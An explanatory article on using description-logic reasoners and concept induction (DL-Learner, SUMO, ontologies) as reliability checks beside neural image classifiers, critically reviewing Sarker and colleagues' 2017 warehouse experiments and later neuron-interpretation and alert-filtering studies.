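# Knowledge-based reasoners run beside neural classifiers as reliability checks

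## What it means to run a reasoner beside a classifier

A neural classifier is a trained network that takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns it one or more labels from a fixed list. A reasoner is a program that derives conclusions from explicit statements and finds contradictions among them. Engineers can run both on the same case and compare the results, treating agreement as a sign that the label is reliable and disagreement as a warning.

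Suppose the network labels a photograph "outdoor warehouse". The reasoner receives a list of things in the picture, including a ceiling and shelves, and a rule that no picture of an outdoor warehouse contains a ceiling. It concludes that the picture does not show an outdoor warehouse. The two results conflict, so the system flags the case for a second look. The wrong label in this example is invented. Sarker, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies*, worked with photographs of this kind, but they took the labels from a dataset and assumed that a network had produced them, so their study had no classifier to check.

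The conflict alone does not show where the mistake lies. The network may have mislabelled the picture. The person or program that drew up the list may have mistaken an awning for a ceiling. Or the general statement may be false, since some open-air storage yards have a covered bay. Such a check is hard to judge largely because an alarm looks the same in all these cases.

### Why the classifier's confidence is not enough

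The last layer of a typical classifier produces one number per label. A standard function, the softmax, turns these numbers z₁, …, zₙ into positive scores that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The label with the largest score becomes the output, and people commonly read that score as the network's confidence. (A classifier that may assign several labels at once usually computes a separate score between 0 and 1 for each, and outputs every label above some threshold.)

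A label with a score of 0.95 can still be wrong. The network computes the score from the same weights as the label, so whatever made it mistake a hall for a yard also raised the score for "yard". The softmax scores must also add up to one over a fixed list of labels, so a photograph of something not on the list still gets a full set of scores, and sometimes one of them is very high.

Engineers can test a classifier's scores against labelled data. They call the classifier calibrated if, for example, about 95 per cent of the cases scored at 0.95 have the right label. Calibration describes cases as a group, so it does not show which of a thousand cases scored at 0.95 are the fifty or so errors. A classifier calibrated on one collection of photographs also may not be calibrated on photographs from another place or camera.

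A knowledge-based reasoner is appealing as a check on a neural classifier because it is built differently. In their 1999 survey *Hybrid Neural Systems*, McGarry, Wermter and MacIntyre write that neural networks cope well with noisy or incomplete data but offer little explanation of their outputs, while rules are easy to read but break down when the data are noisy or no rule covers the situation. Comparing the two systems' outputs should expose some of their failures, but this depends largely on whether they fail on different cases.

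### Ontologies, axioms and facts

The reasoner's general statements come from an ontology, a formal vocabulary of classes (Window, Building) and relations (contains), with axioms that state how these are connected. Hitzler, Bader and Garcez describe ontologies in *Ontology Learning as a Use-Case for Neural-Symbolic Integration* as conceptual background that lets machines put information into context. For example, an axiom that every truck is a vehicle lets the reasoner apply a statement about vehicles to a picture whose list mentions only a truck.

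An upper ontology supplies very general classes, such as object, process and agent, that many domains can share. The Suggested Upper Merged Ontology (SUMO), which Sarker and colleagues used, has about 25,000 terms. Its class Road falls under SelfConnectedObject, the class of objects that are not made up of disconnected parts. Few people would think of a road that way, but classes this general let an ontology connect roads with things from quite different domains.

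An ontology's axioms describe classes in general. To reason about one photograph, the program also needs facts about individuals, such as that this picture contains this object and that the object is a ceiling. The axioms and facts together form a knowledge base. Logicians call the axioms the TBox and the facts the ABox. Usage of "ontology" varies, and Sarker and colleagues apply it to the whole knowledge base. Using it only for the axioms keeps them distinct from the facts, which is useful because the two go wrong for different reasons.

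Most of this work uses description logics, a family of languages deliberately made less expressive than full first-order logic to keep them decidable, meaning a program can always determine in finite time whether a statement follows from a knowledge base. Description logics underlie the Web Ontology Language (OWL), the standard format for ontologies on the web. They describe sets of individuals using class expressions. The basic language, ALC, builds these from named classes using "not" (¬), "and" (⊓), "or" (⊔) and two restrictions on relations, which require that at least one (∃) or every (∀) related individual belong to a given class.

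| Notation | Plain English |
|---|---|
| ∃contains.Window | Contains some Window: at least one thing in it is a window |
| ∀contains.¬Floor | Contains only things that are not Floor |
| Truck ⊑ Vehicle | Every truck is a vehicle (an axiom) |
| Ceiling(c1) | The individual c1 is a ceiling (a fact) |
| contains(photo1, c1) | photo1 contains c1 (a fact) |

The general statement in the warehouse case is the axiom

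OutdoorWarehouse ⊑ ∀contains.¬Ceiling

In first-order logic, this means that for every x, if x is an OutdoorWarehouse picture, then for every y, if x contains y, y is not a Ceiling. In plain English, no picture of an outdoor warehouse contains a ceiling. The expression ∀contains.¬Ceiling, read as "contains only things that are not ceilings", does not require the picture to contain anything, so a picture of nothing also satisfies it.

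### Deduction and concept induction

Deduction derives what must be true if the knowledge base is true. In the warehouse case, if photo1 were an OutdoorWarehouse picture, then by the axiom nothing in it could be a ceiling. But the facts include that photo1 contains c1 and that c1 is a ceiling, so photo1 is not an OutdoorWarehouse picture. The shelves don't affect this result, because no axiom links shelves to either kind of warehouse. Listing more objects strengthens the check only if the ontology has axioms that apply to them.

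The direction of the axiom also matters, because it lets the reasoner reject the label "outdoor warehouse" but never confirm it. Confirming it would require the reverse axiom, ∀contains.¬Ceiling ⊑ OutdoorWarehouse, which would make every beach an outdoor warehouse. People can usually list several things that rule a scene out, but can much less often give a short list of things that guarantee it. So when a reasoner agrees with a classifier, it has often only failed to find a contradiction, which is weaker support than independently deriving the same label.

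Axioms have to come from somewhere, and one source is concept induction: learning a class expression that covers a set of positive examples and excludes a set of negative ones. A textbook case, Michalski's trains, has two groups of toy trains with differently shaped cars. Given descriptions of both groups, the learning program DL-Learner returns

∃hasCar.(Closed ⊓ Short)

or "has some car that is both closed and short", which is true of every train in the positive group and of none in the other. The program prefers shorter expressions, and in its standard setting it returns approximate ones when no expression fits exactly.

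A deduced conclusion is true if its premises are true, but an induced expression is only known to fit the examples used to produce it, and a new example may contradict it. Sarker and colleagues induced ∀contains.¬Ceiling from three photographs of outdoor warehouses and three of indoor ones. If an engineer makes such an expression an axiom, the reasoner will apply it without exception, however few examples it came from.

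### What the facts leave out

Description logics work under the open-world assumption, under which a statement that is neither in the knowledge base nor implied by it is unknown rather than false. Databases usually treat missing statements as false, so if an airline's timetable has no Tuesday flight to Oslo, there isn't one.

Suppose the list for a photograph mentions a road, a window and a building. The reasoner can derive ∃contains.Window, that the photograph contains a window, since one window is enough. A reader would also assume that the photograph contains no ceiling, but the reasoner cannot derive this, written ∀contains.¬Ceiling, because the list might be incomplete. To do so, it would need a statement that the list is complete and axioms in the ontology which imply that roads, windows and buildings are not ceilings.

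Missing facts and false facts therefore affect the check differently. When a fact is missing, the reasoner tends to report nothing, so it misses an error it could have caught. A false fact, such as an awning recorded as a ceiling, can make it reject a correct label. A system can avoid the first problem by treating each list of objects as complete. The learner in the experiment must have done something similar for ∀contains.¬Ceiling to count as true of the outdoor photographs. But every omission then becomes a false statement. One of the warehouse photographs that Sarker and colleagues used shows a man driving a forklift, but the recorded objects do not include him, so under a closed-world reading the picture has no person in it.

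### Three arrangements

A parallel reasoner gets its facts from the case itself through symbol extraction, which turns a raw input into statements such as contains(photo1, c1). Other systems also combine a classifier and a reasoner, and writers do not always distinguish them from parallel reasoners, although the designs support different claims.

| Arrangement | What the reasoner works on | Claim it can support |
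|---|---|---|
| Parallel reasoner | Facts extracted from the same case | The label fits, or conflicts with, other evidence about this case |
| Output checker | The classifier's labels only | The labels contradict one another or an axiom |
| Loop with a feedback channel | Either of these, with findings that change the classifier's training or inputs | The classifier itself has improved |

An output checker can detect an error when a classifier labels one photograph both "indoor" and "beach", if an axiom excludes that combination. It misses wrong labels that are consistent with each other, so it can detect almost no errors when the classifier gives only one label. The label "outdoor warehouse", for example, contradicts nothing on its own, whatever the photograph shows.

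A parallel reasoner can catch that error because it has evidence that did not pass through the classifier's output. The more independent this evidence is of the classifier, the more their agreement is worth. In practice, another neural network often extracts this evidence. If that network learned from the same photographs as the classifier, or shares some of its layers, both may go wrong on the same dark or cluttered image. The classifier and reasoner can then give the same wrong answer without raising an alarm.

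A feedback channel is any route by which the reasoner's findings change the classifier's training or inputs, most obviously retraining on flagged cases. Unlike the other arrangements, it can support the claim that the classifier has improved. But a network trained to satisfy the reasoner will agree with it more often, even where the reasoner is wrong, so rising agreement is no longer evidence of accuracy. Showing accuracy requires a test against independently labelled cases.

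Running a reasoner in parallel with a neural network is an older idea than deep learning. *Effective Integration of Symbolic and Connectionist Approaches through a Hybrid Representation* (Moreno, Civitarese and colleagues, 2019) summarises Melanie Hilario's mid-1990s overview, which sorted systems with separate neural and symbolic parts into four modes. In chainprocessing, one part prepares or finishes the other's work. In subprocessing, one is embedded in the other. In metaprocessing, one solves the problem while the other has a role at a different level. Coprocessing, in which the two are "equal partners" in solving the problem, is close to the parallel arrangement described here, but it is broader than a reliability check because the partners may also divide the work between them.

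McGarry and colleagues come nearer with their "parallel configuration", in which a neural network and a rule-based system work on common data. The reason they give is to compare the classifications "for greater confidence and reliability", and feedback between the parts is optional. They report no measurement of how much the comparison improves reliability, and the parallel systems they describe in detail all pass information between the parts as they work. They also mention an earlier scheme by Larry Medsker with a "standalone" class, in which the parts do not interact at all, and they doubt that this class should be called hybrid. A parallel reasoner without feedback only just counts as part of a hybrid by that standard, because it and the classifier interact only when something compares their answers.

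### Detection, correction and repeated errors

Detection means flagging a label as probably wrong, while correction also requires replacing it with one more likely to be right. In the warehouse case, the reasoner has ruled out "outdoor warehouse", but the picture might still show an indoor warehouse, a workshop or a supermarket. If there were only two labels and every picture had to fit one of them, ruling out one would mean the other was correct. With more labels, the system needs a positive reason to choose a particular one, or a fallback such as the classifier's highest-scoring label that does not contradict the facts.

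A reasoner can be useful for detecting a classifier's errors and still lower accuracy when the system uses it to correct them. In a made-up example, the classifier labels 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and the reasoner raises an alarm on 60 of the 100 errors and 45 of the correct labels. Among the 895 photographs without an alarm, 855 labels are right, or about 95.5 per cent, compared with 90 per cent overall. A person who reviews the 105 alarms finds an error in more than half of them. But if the system automatically replaces the label at every alarm, and finds the right replacement for half of the 60 errors, it gains 30 correct labels and loses 45, so accuracy falls from 90 per cent to 88.5 per cent.

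In both cases the classifier's weights stay as training left them, so it will give the same photograph the same wrong label tomorrow and is likely to mislabel similar photographs in the same way. The next thousand photographs of the same kind will produce about a hundred new errors, and the reasoner has to catch each one separately. The forty errors it missed the first time point to a type of error that will keep getting past it until someone changes the ontology, the extraction step or the classifier.

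## The first system: DL-Learner and the SUMO ontology on scene images

In 2017, Sarker and colleagues set out to explain what trained neural networks do, and mentioned catching a network's mistakes only in passing. Researchers had long extracted rules from trained networks, but the rules used propositional logic, which cannot describe objects and their relations, and the rule sets were often too large for people to follow. Background knowledge can shorten them. Suppose two rules describe a network's behaviour, one for pictures with an oak and one for pictures with a maple. If an ontology places both under Tree, a program can replace the two rules with one about trees. The new rule is easier to read, but it also covers birches, which nobody has tested the network on.

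In their design, the network classifies a set of inputs, and a program describes each input as an individual in a knowledge base. Inputs with the label in question become positive examples, and the others become negative examples. DL-Learner then searches for class expressions that separate the two groups. Sarker and Hitzler (2018) describe this search in *Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics* as a cycle of generating and testing. DL-Learner might start from "contains something" and generate narrower candidates, such as "contains a transitway" and later "contains a road". A reasoner tests each candidate against the examples, and DL-Learner keeps refining the ones that fit best.

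### Six photographs of warehouses

The images came from ADE20K, a collection of more than 20,000 photographs of scenes, each with a scene type and human annotations of the objects in it. For the first experiment, Sarker and colleagues took three outdoor warehouses as positive examples and three indoor warehouses as negative ones. They recorded only which kinds of objects were present in each photograph, ignoring how many there were and whether any were partly hidden.

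| Photograph | Objects in the knowledge base |
|---|---|
| Outdoor 1 | road, window, door, wheel, sidewalk, truck, box, building |
| Outdoor 2 | tree, road, window, timber, building, lumber |
| Outdoor 3 | hand, sidewalk, clock, steps, door, face, building, window, road |
| Indoor 1 | shelf, ceiling, floor |
| Indoor 2 | box, floor, wall, ceiling, product |
| Indoor 3 | ceiling, wall, shelf, floor, product |

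Where SUMO had no class for a kind of object, the team created one and chose a place for it in the hierarchy.

They also dropped objects that did not map easily to SUMO. In the slides for *Explaining Trained Networks Through Semantic Web Background Knowledge*, Hitzler (2017), one of the team, shows the full annotations for what is evidently Outdoor 1, which also include a sky, a hut and a pallet. An open sky is probably the best single sign of an outdoor scene, but it could not appear in any expression DL-Learner returned. The facts could also have gone wrong for Outdoor 3, where the "hand" and "face" presumably belong to the clock. A program that matched words to classes might have entered them as human body parts.

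DL-Learner returned ten expressions. Eight have the form ∃contains.X, where X is Window, Building, Road, Roadway, LandTransitway, Transitway, LandArea or SelfConnectedObject. The other two are ∀contains.¬Floor and ∀contains.¬Ceiling. Sarker and colleagues found results such as ∃contains.LandArea the most interesting, because no annotation mentions a land area and the class came from SUMO.

The ten expressions amount to fewer than ten independent reliability checks, because they depend on five kinds of object: road, window, building, floor and ceiling. All three outdoor photographs contain a road, and six of the expressions (Road and the five more general classes) apparently hold because of it. If someone mistook a canal for a road, all six would be wrong.

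SelfConnectedObject covers the outdoor photographs because SUMO places roads under it. To exclude the indoor ones, it must not have covered boxes, shelves or floors in the knowledge base, which is odd because a box is surely in one piece. The expression seems to separate the photographs because of how the hierarchy classified, or failed to classify, these objects, and has little to do with warehouses.

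### Testing the expressions on a seventh photograph

Nobody applied the ten expressions to a new picture, but it is easy to do by hand. If a photograph's list contains a window, a floor, a shelf and a ceiling, most people would guess that it shows an indoor warehouse with a window.

| Expression | If the list is complete | If the list may be incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| ∃contains.Window | True | True |
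| ∀contains.¬Floor | False | False |
| ∀contains.¬Ceiling | False | False |
| ∃contains.Building | False | Unknown |
| ∃contains.Road, and the same with Roadway, LandTransitway, Transitway or LandArea | False | Unknown |
| ∃contains.SelfConnectedObject | Depends on whether the ontology places windows under this class | True if it does, otherwise unknown |

The reasoner classifies the new photograph as outdoor if an engineer uses "contains a window" as the test for outdoor warehouses, and as indoor if the test is "contains no floor". Both expressions fitted the original six photographs perfectly, so those photographs give no reason to prefer either. If the engineer adds both as definitions of an outdoor warehouse, the new photograph makes the knowledge base inconsistent.

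DL-Learner favors shorter expressions, which makes this problem worse. "Contains a window" is shorter because it has no negation, and it comes first in the published list of ten. It fitted only because none of the three indoor warehouses had a window in its annotations. A check built on this expression would raise a false alarm if a classifier correctly labeled the new photograph "indoor warehouse", and would accept the incorrect label "outdoor warehouse".

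A vote among the ten would give the right answer here, at least if the list is complete. But five of the votes against "outdoor" all depend on the list having no road. An outdoor yard photographed from an angle that hides the road would lose the same five votes.

Six photographs are too few to rule out much. If a kind of object appears in half of all photographs, whatever the scene, the chance that it appears in all three outdoor photographs and none of the indoor ones is (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. The reverse pattern is equally likely, so about one such kind of object in 32 would separate the groups perfectly. The six lists mention twenty kinds of object, and SUMO adds more general classes above them, so an accidental perfect fit would not be surprising.

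### Four more comparisons

Sarker and colleagues ran four more experiments in the same way and published one example expression from each. The warehouse photographs in these experiments included both indoor and outdoor shots.

| Positive examples | Negative examples | Example expression |
|---|---|---|
| 4 workrooms | 8 warehouses | ∃contains.(DurableGood ⊓ ¬ForestProduct) |
| 8 warehouses | 4 workrooms | ∀contains.(¬Furniture ⊓ ¬IndustrialSupply) |
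| 8 markets | 8 warehouses, 4 workrooms | ∃contains.SentientAgent |
| 4 mountains | 8 warehouses, 4 workrooms | ∃contains.BodyOfWater |

The workroom expression means "contains a durable good that is not a forest product". Durable goods in SUMO include furniture, machinery and appliances. The expression presumably excludes forest products because one of the outdoor warehouse images shows timber.

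With the groups swapped, DL-Learner described warehouses as containing neither furniture nor industrial supplies, a class that includes machinery. "No furniture" was not enough by itself because SUMO does not count a shelf as furniture. Moving Shelf under Furniture would have created another problem, since "no furniture" would then have been false of every warehouse with a shelf in its annotations. A check that used this expression would depend on a decision about shelves made for quite different purposes.

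The market expression, "contains a sentient agent", is true of every market photograph because they all show people. It excludes the warehouses only because nobody annotated the man driving a forklift in one of them. If someone corrected that omission, a reasoner using the expression to recognise markets would mistake that warehouse for a market. More accurate annotations would make the verdict worse because DL-Learner fitted the expression to the inaccurate ones.

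All four mountain photographs show a river or a lake, while the negative examples, warehouses and workrooms, contain no water. DL-Learner only searches for a difference between the groups it receives, so "contains a body of water" is enough to separate them. The same description would not distinguish the mountain photographs from ones of beaches or harbours.

Sarker and colleagues call these experiments very preliminary and say they were meant only to show that the method is feasible. They suggest that explanations from such a system could help people catch errors. A person reading one might notice that the software had missed the forklift driver, or had treated water as a sign of mountains, and could then correct the decision. The proposal relies on the person to detect the error and includes no automatic comparison of two verdicts.

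### The later reading as "reliability support"

Alirezaie, Längkvist and colleagues described the same work as something closer to a reliability check in *A Symbolic Approach for Explaining Errors in Image Classification Tasks* (2018). They write that DL-Learner "works in parallel with the classifier and accepts the same data as input". When its output is compatible with the classifier's, this can be seen as "a reliability support" as well as an interpretation of the classification. Their 2019 paper, *Semantic Referee*, repeats the passage almost word for word, so it is not a separate assessment. Neither paper tests this view, and both go on to present the team's own systems for satellite images.

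The idea is reasonable as a proposal, but it doesn't accurately describe the 2017 experiments, which used ADE20K's labels rather than a classifier's output. If nearly all those labels were right, nearly any disagreement would have been the reasoner's mistake, so the experiments could have produced many false alarms but hardly any true ones.

The claim about "the same data" also needs qualifying, because an image classifier receives pixels, while DL-Learner received short lists based on what people had seen in the pictures. *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023), a later paper that used a real network, states that such annotations are not part of the network's input. Human annotations make the reasoner's evidence more independent, which is good for a check. But running the check on new photographs would require either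 paying people to annotate each one or using object recognition software. Sarker and colleagues expected to use such software eventually, but it would add errors of its own.

DL-Learner's output is also a class expression, which cannot be compared directly with a label. A reasoner first has to apply the expression to a picture, and the 2017 work involved only pictures that DL-Learner had already used as examples.

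The most serious problem is where the examples come from. In the design, the network's own classifications decide which pictures are positive examples and which are negative. If the network mislabels a picture, that picture joins the wrong group, and DL-Learner looks for an expression that fits the groups as they stand. The six warehouse photographs show how easily this can hide a mistake. Suppose a network had labelled five of them correctly and one wrongly:

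| Photograph with the wrong label | Expression for "outdoor" that still fits all six labels |
|---|---|
| Indoor 1, labelled outdoor | ∀contains.¬Wall (contains no wall) |
| Indoor 2, labelled outdoor | ∀contains.¬Shelf (contains no shelf) |
| Outdoor 2, labelled indoor | ∃contains.Door (contains a door) |

In each of these cases, DL-Learner could return a short, plausible expression, and the reasoner's results would match the network's for every photograph, including the mislabelled one. If the network mislabelled one of the other three photographs, no expression naming a single kind of object from the lists would fit. DL-Learner would then need a longer expression or a more general class, or it would return an approximate expression that left out a photograph. That might be the mislabelled one, which would at least give a reason to look at it again.

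In the actual experiments, people supplied the labels, so a network's errors could not have affected the expressions. Sarker and colleagues could have applied the expressions to new photographs labelled by a real network and counted the alarms on wrong and correct labels. They did not, so the system has no measured detection rate.

### Faster search and a turn to hidden neurons

Sarker and Hitzler report that one run of DL-Learner on the material from the 2017 experiments could easily take more than two hours, and that a proper study on a larger scale would need thousands of runs. Most of that time went on running the reasoner, which DL-Learner calls for every candidate expression.

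Their alternative, ECII (Efficient Concept Induction from Instances), calls the reasoner only once, to work out which individuals belong to which classes. It then builds candidate expressions of a few fixed forms and tests them by comparing sets, which is much faster but only approximates full reasoning. They measured accuracy as the share of examples that an expression places on the correct side:

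accuracy = (positive examples covered + negative examples not covered) / all examples

On the 2017 settings, DL-Learner took 983 seconds on average and reached an accuracy of 1.0. ECII took 20.8 seconds, but its accuracy averaged only 0.673. A person might still find a possible explanation in an expression that misclassifies about a third of its own examples, but it would be a poor check on a classifier.

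With a larger knowledge base of 12,193 axioms, DL-Learner ran for 75 minutes and found no better description than "contains something", which is true of every picture and scored 0.375. ECII scored 0.937 in 51 seconds. These scores measure how well each program described the examples it had received, not how well it described new pictures.

With a faster program, the group turned to studying what the neurons inside a network respond to. Sarker and colleagues had planned to study sets of neurons, but the later work examined them one at a time. Dalal and colleagues trained a real classifier on ten types of scene from ADE20K, such as bathrooms, highways and skyscrapers. They passed 1,370 photographs through it and looked at the 64 neurons in the layer just before the output. For each neuron they studied, they used pictures that activated it strongly as positive examples and pictures that activated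 it weakly or not at all as negative ones. They replaced SUMO with a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia.

Some results were vague. For one neuron, the fifty best expressions reduced to fifteen words, among them chair, floor, lamp, painting and window, which would suit almost any furnished room. To test the words, the team downloaded pictures of each from Google and checked whether they activated the neuron.

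This classifier labelled 87.5 per cent of its validation photographs correctly and got about one in eight wrong. Researchers now had a trained network with real mistakes, along with human annotations of the same kind of picture. But the study examined what activates a neuron and did not use the expressions to look for those mistakes. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) extended this work by comparing concept induction with two other ways of naming what neurons respond to, one using the image-and-text model CLIP and the other using GPT-4. They too judged the methods by how well the names matched the network's internal activity.

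Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure on SUN2012, a different collection of scenes. They counted a neuron's description as confirmed if at least 80 per cent of the web pictures retrieved for it activated the neuron. They confirmed descriptions for 32 of 64 neurons, compared with 19 in the earlier work on ADE20K. Three of the 32 then failed a statistical test of whether the neuron responds more strongly to its own concept than to others.

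Even the confirmed neurons varied a great deal. The "crosswalk" neuron had a median activation of 3.20 on pictures of crosswalks and zero on other pictures. One of the "cars" neurons, which was among the three that failed, had medians of 1.58 on pictures of cars and 1.03 on others. The crosswalk neuron might be of some use for supplying a reasoner with facts, and the cars neuron of very little. Such neurons would also be poor independent evidence, since they are part of the classifier under test.

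*Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) applies the method to audio instead of scene images, using DL-Learner to describe neurons in networks that recognise musical genres and instruments. Its ontology is a set of tags with no hierarchy, so the reasoner can add little general knowledge.

Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, applied DL-Learner to networks that classify crop images. They calculated properties such as edges and texture from each image instead of using human annotations. The resulting expressions concern texture rather than objects such as ceilings or trucks. On held-out images, they confirmed 13,164 of 48,013 links between a neuron and a property, or 27.4 per cent.

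They also compared these links with an earlier measure of how much the networks depended on background. The confirmation rate was lowest, at 19.2 per cent, for a cassava dataset with a strong background bias, and highest, at 40.5 per cent, for a sugarcane dataset with a moderate one. So the share of neurons with clear descriptions doesn't seem to be a usable warning that a network is relying on the wrong part of an image.

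### Concept induction as a filter for false alerts

No published study appears to have measured how many of an image classifier's errors can be caught with induced logical expressions. *Providing Error Detection for Deep Learning Image Classifiers Using Self-Explainability* (2022) comes close, since it uses the presence or absence of concepts to detect when a classifier has confused one class with another. But it selects individual concepts by scoring their importance and similarity rather than inducing logical expressions from examples.

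The closest thing to a test comes from computer security research by a different group, mostly at Siemens. In *Detection, Explanation and Filtering of Cyber Attacks Combining Symbolic and Sub-Symbolic Methods*, Himmelhuber, Dold and colleagues (2022) worked with a small demonstration factory with a conveyor belt, sensors and several computers. A graph neural network, which learns from connections between things, learned what normal activity looked like and raised an alert when something unusual happened. Such networks tend to raise many false alerts, which experts then have to review by hand.

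DL-Learner learned class expressions for the alerts. One describes a security breach as something whose connection receives a service via SSH, a protocol for logging in to other computers. A reasoner then checked each alert against the expressions. If none applied, the alert had no explanation, and the system could filter it out. Himmelhuber and colleagues left the network unchanged and report that this filtering reduced false alerts by 66 per cent, while the system could still explain every true alert. The reduction rose to 93 per cent when they also used fidelity, which measures the overlap between the expression and the part of the data that most influenced the network's decision.

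This is encouraging and somewhat surprising, because the examples again come from the network's own output. In *Combining Sub-Symbolic and Symbolic Methods for Explainability*, Himmelhuber, Grimm and colleagues (2021) define the positive examples as the cases the network assigned to a category and the negative ones as the rest. The filter therefore tests whether an alert fits the network's usual pattern. That can be enough to catch a stray mistake, just as a mislabelled warehouse may be the one picture an approximate expression leaves out.

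The filter should work much less well for mistakes that the network makes regularly. If harmless software updates set off the same alert every week, those alerts become positive examples too, and DL-Learner may learn an expression that covers them. The test also used only one demonstration system, and the researchers triggered the suspicious events themselves. The filter only examines alerts, so it can't help with attacks that the network doesn't detect.

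## Choosing the ontology and turning inputs into facts

Before the reasoner can run, an engineer has to choose an ontology and a way to turn each input into facts. Either choice can determine the result. In the 2017 experiments, the result for one expression depended on whether SUMO classifies a shelf as furniture, and the result for another depended on an annotator having left out a forklift driver.

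### Three upper ontologies and a domain ontology

Niles and Pease's *Linking Lexicons and Ontologies* describes SUMO as a merger of publicly available ontologies into a single structure. In February 2003 it had about 1,000 terms and 4,000 assertions. Its developers have since added many everyday and specialist classes, bringing it to the roughly 25,000 terms that attracted Sarker and colleagues.

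DOLCE, the Descriptive Ontology for Linguistic and Cognitive Engineering, is much smaller and follows distinctions that people make in ordinary language. It separates endurants (things, such as a bridge) from perdurants (events, such as the bridge's collapse), and has further classes for qualities and abstract entities. BFO, the Basic Formal Ontology, similarly separates continuants, which persist through time, from occurrents, which unfold over it. Lopes, Carbonera and colleagues explain in *Unveiling influential factors in classifying domain entities into top-level ontology concepts* that BFO then divides continuants by what they depend on. A rock exists on its own, its colour exists only in that rock, and a computer program needs some computer to run on but can be copied from one to another.

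BFO has no class for roads or windows. Those classes belong in the domain ontologies below it, which each cover one subject in detail. *Making AI meaningful again* (2019) reports that about 300 ontology initiatives use BFO this way. OntoCity, which Alirezaie and colleagues used with satellite images, is a domain ontology. It extends GeoSPARQL, a standard vocabulary for map data, with classes for city features, such as mobile and stationary ones.

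| Ontology | Main contents | Logic | Reasoning cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUMO | Objects, processes, attributes and many everyday classes, such as Road | SUO-KIF, which goes beyond first-order logic | High: the full version needs translation and a theorem prover |
| DOLCE | Endurants, perdurants, qualities, abstract entities | First-order logic with operators for necessity and possibility; simpler OWL versions exist | High for the full theory, low for the simplest OWL versions |
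| BFO | Continuants and occurrents | First-order logic and OWL | Low in OWL, where most of the cost comes from the domain ontology below it |
| OntoCity | City features and their spatial relations | Description logic | Depends on the map, since a program must also work out which regions touch or overlap |

First-order logic, unlike description logics, is not decidable, so a program may search for a proof forever. In *Commonsense Reasoning Using WordNet and SUMO*, Álvez, Gonzalez-Dios and Rigau (2019) generated thousands of commonsense statements, such as "all smoking is breathing", and had theorem provers try to prove each statement and its negation from a first-order version of SUMO's core. In a random sample of 169 statements, the provers settled 82 and ran out of time or memory on 87.

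They then checked the failures by hand. In 51 of the 87, SUMO's classes matched the meanings of the words, so a proof was possible in principle. SUMO lacked the necessary information in 45 of these, and in the other six a proof existed but the provers had not found it. Missing knowledge was therefore a bigger problem than speed. But an engineer who sees only that the prover has stopped can't tell these two cases apart, and in a reliability check both would look as if nothing were wrong.

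### Whether upper-level classes help

The main argument for upper-level classes is that they reduce the number of rules needed. When Alirezaie and colleagues moved to a second set of aerial images, they had three new labels, airplane, car and ship. They added a rule about size, because these things are generally smaller than buildings or bodies of water. If an ontology has a general class for vehicles, one such rule covers all three labels, and it will also cover buses if someone adds that label later.

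A size rule can reject the label "car" for something as large as a warehouse, but it doesn't help when the classifier labels a small ship as a car. This is a serious limitation because classifiers tend to confuse things that look alike, which are often of the same general kind.

Roads and railroads are a clear case. Both are independent continuants in BFO and endurants in DOLCE, and both would fit SUMO's class LandTransitway. Suppose the ontology has only these axioms about them:

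Road ⊑ LandTransitway

Railroad ⊑ LandTransitway

The ontology may have any number of further axioms about land transitways and the classes above them, but it stays the same if we swap "Road" and "Railroad" throughout. So unless the facts mention roads or railroads, any that contradict the label "road" also contradict "railroad", and the reasoner can't reject only one of them. Adding an axiom that nothing is both a road and a railroad doesn't help, because that axiom is symmetrical too.

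To separate railroads from roads, someone has to add domain knowledge that is true of only one of them, such as an axiom that railroads do not turn at right angles. The lack of such an axiom may not be noticeable from the classifier's overall accuracy. Railroads cover 2.8 per cent of the Stockholm test area used by Alirezaie and colleagues, compared with 36.9 per cent for roads, so a classifier could label every railroad as a road and lose less than three percentage points of overall accuracy.

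A general distinction is more useful for telling shadow from water. In an ordinary colour image, a road in shadow looks very much like water, and the Stockholm classifier had labels for road and water but none for shadow. OntoCity treats shadows as conceptual features rather than physical ones such as a stretch of land. Water and road both take up ground, so the same patch is rarely both, but a shadow takes up no ground and can lie across a road. This distinction gives a reasoner another possible explanation for a dark patch labelled "water": a road with a shadow on it. It would work just as well for reflections in a shop window, since it isn't specific to cities.

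But it only makes that account possible. To prefer it, the reasoner needs domain knowledge about what casts shadows, and it has to find such an object nearby. *Neuro-Symbolic Spatio-Temporal Reasoning* (2022) objects that the reasoner could still mistake a dark region of water next to a tall building for shadow. This is unlikely to be rare in Stockholm, where water covers 22.4 per cent of the test area.

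Upper-level distinctions can also cause false contradictions. WordNet, a large database of English word meanings, classifies clouds as physical phenomena. Álvez and colleagues found that the standard mapping links "physical phenomenon" to SUMO's class NaturalProcess, and that in SUMO nothing can be both a Cloud and a NaturalProcess. Both classifications are reasonable, but a reasoner given both could flag every correctly labelled cloud as a contradiction.

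For a check on a few similar labels, I expect most of the useful axioms to come from the domain, with the upper ontology mainly catching gross errors. I base this on only a few examples. A proper test would run the same check with and without the upper classes and compare the alarms.

### Mapping labels to classes

The check can't use an ontology until someone has connected its classes to the classifier's labels. Niles and Pease did this for WordNet, linking all of the nearly 100,000 word meanings in one version to SUMO through three relations. They made the meaning "plant" (the living thing) equivalent to SUMO's class Plant. Christian Science has no class of its own, so they placed it under the broader class ReligiousOrganization. The Underground Railroad, the network that helped people escape slavery, is a single organization, so they made it an instance of Organization.

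For the labels of an image classifier or object detector, the procedure might go as follows:

1. Look at pictures with the label to establish what it means. "Crane" could be a bird or a machine.
2. Search the ontology for a class with that meaning, and read its definition as well as its name.
3. Record how the label relates to the class. If the class is broader, create a new class for the label underneath it.
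4. Go through all the classes above the chosen one and check that each is true of the things in the pictures. The reasoner will apply their axioms too.
5. For each object in a picture, create an individual, state its class and link it to the picture, as in Road(road1) and contains(photo1, road1).
6. Run the reasoner on pictures with correct labels. Any contradiction must come from the mapping, the axioms or the list of objects.

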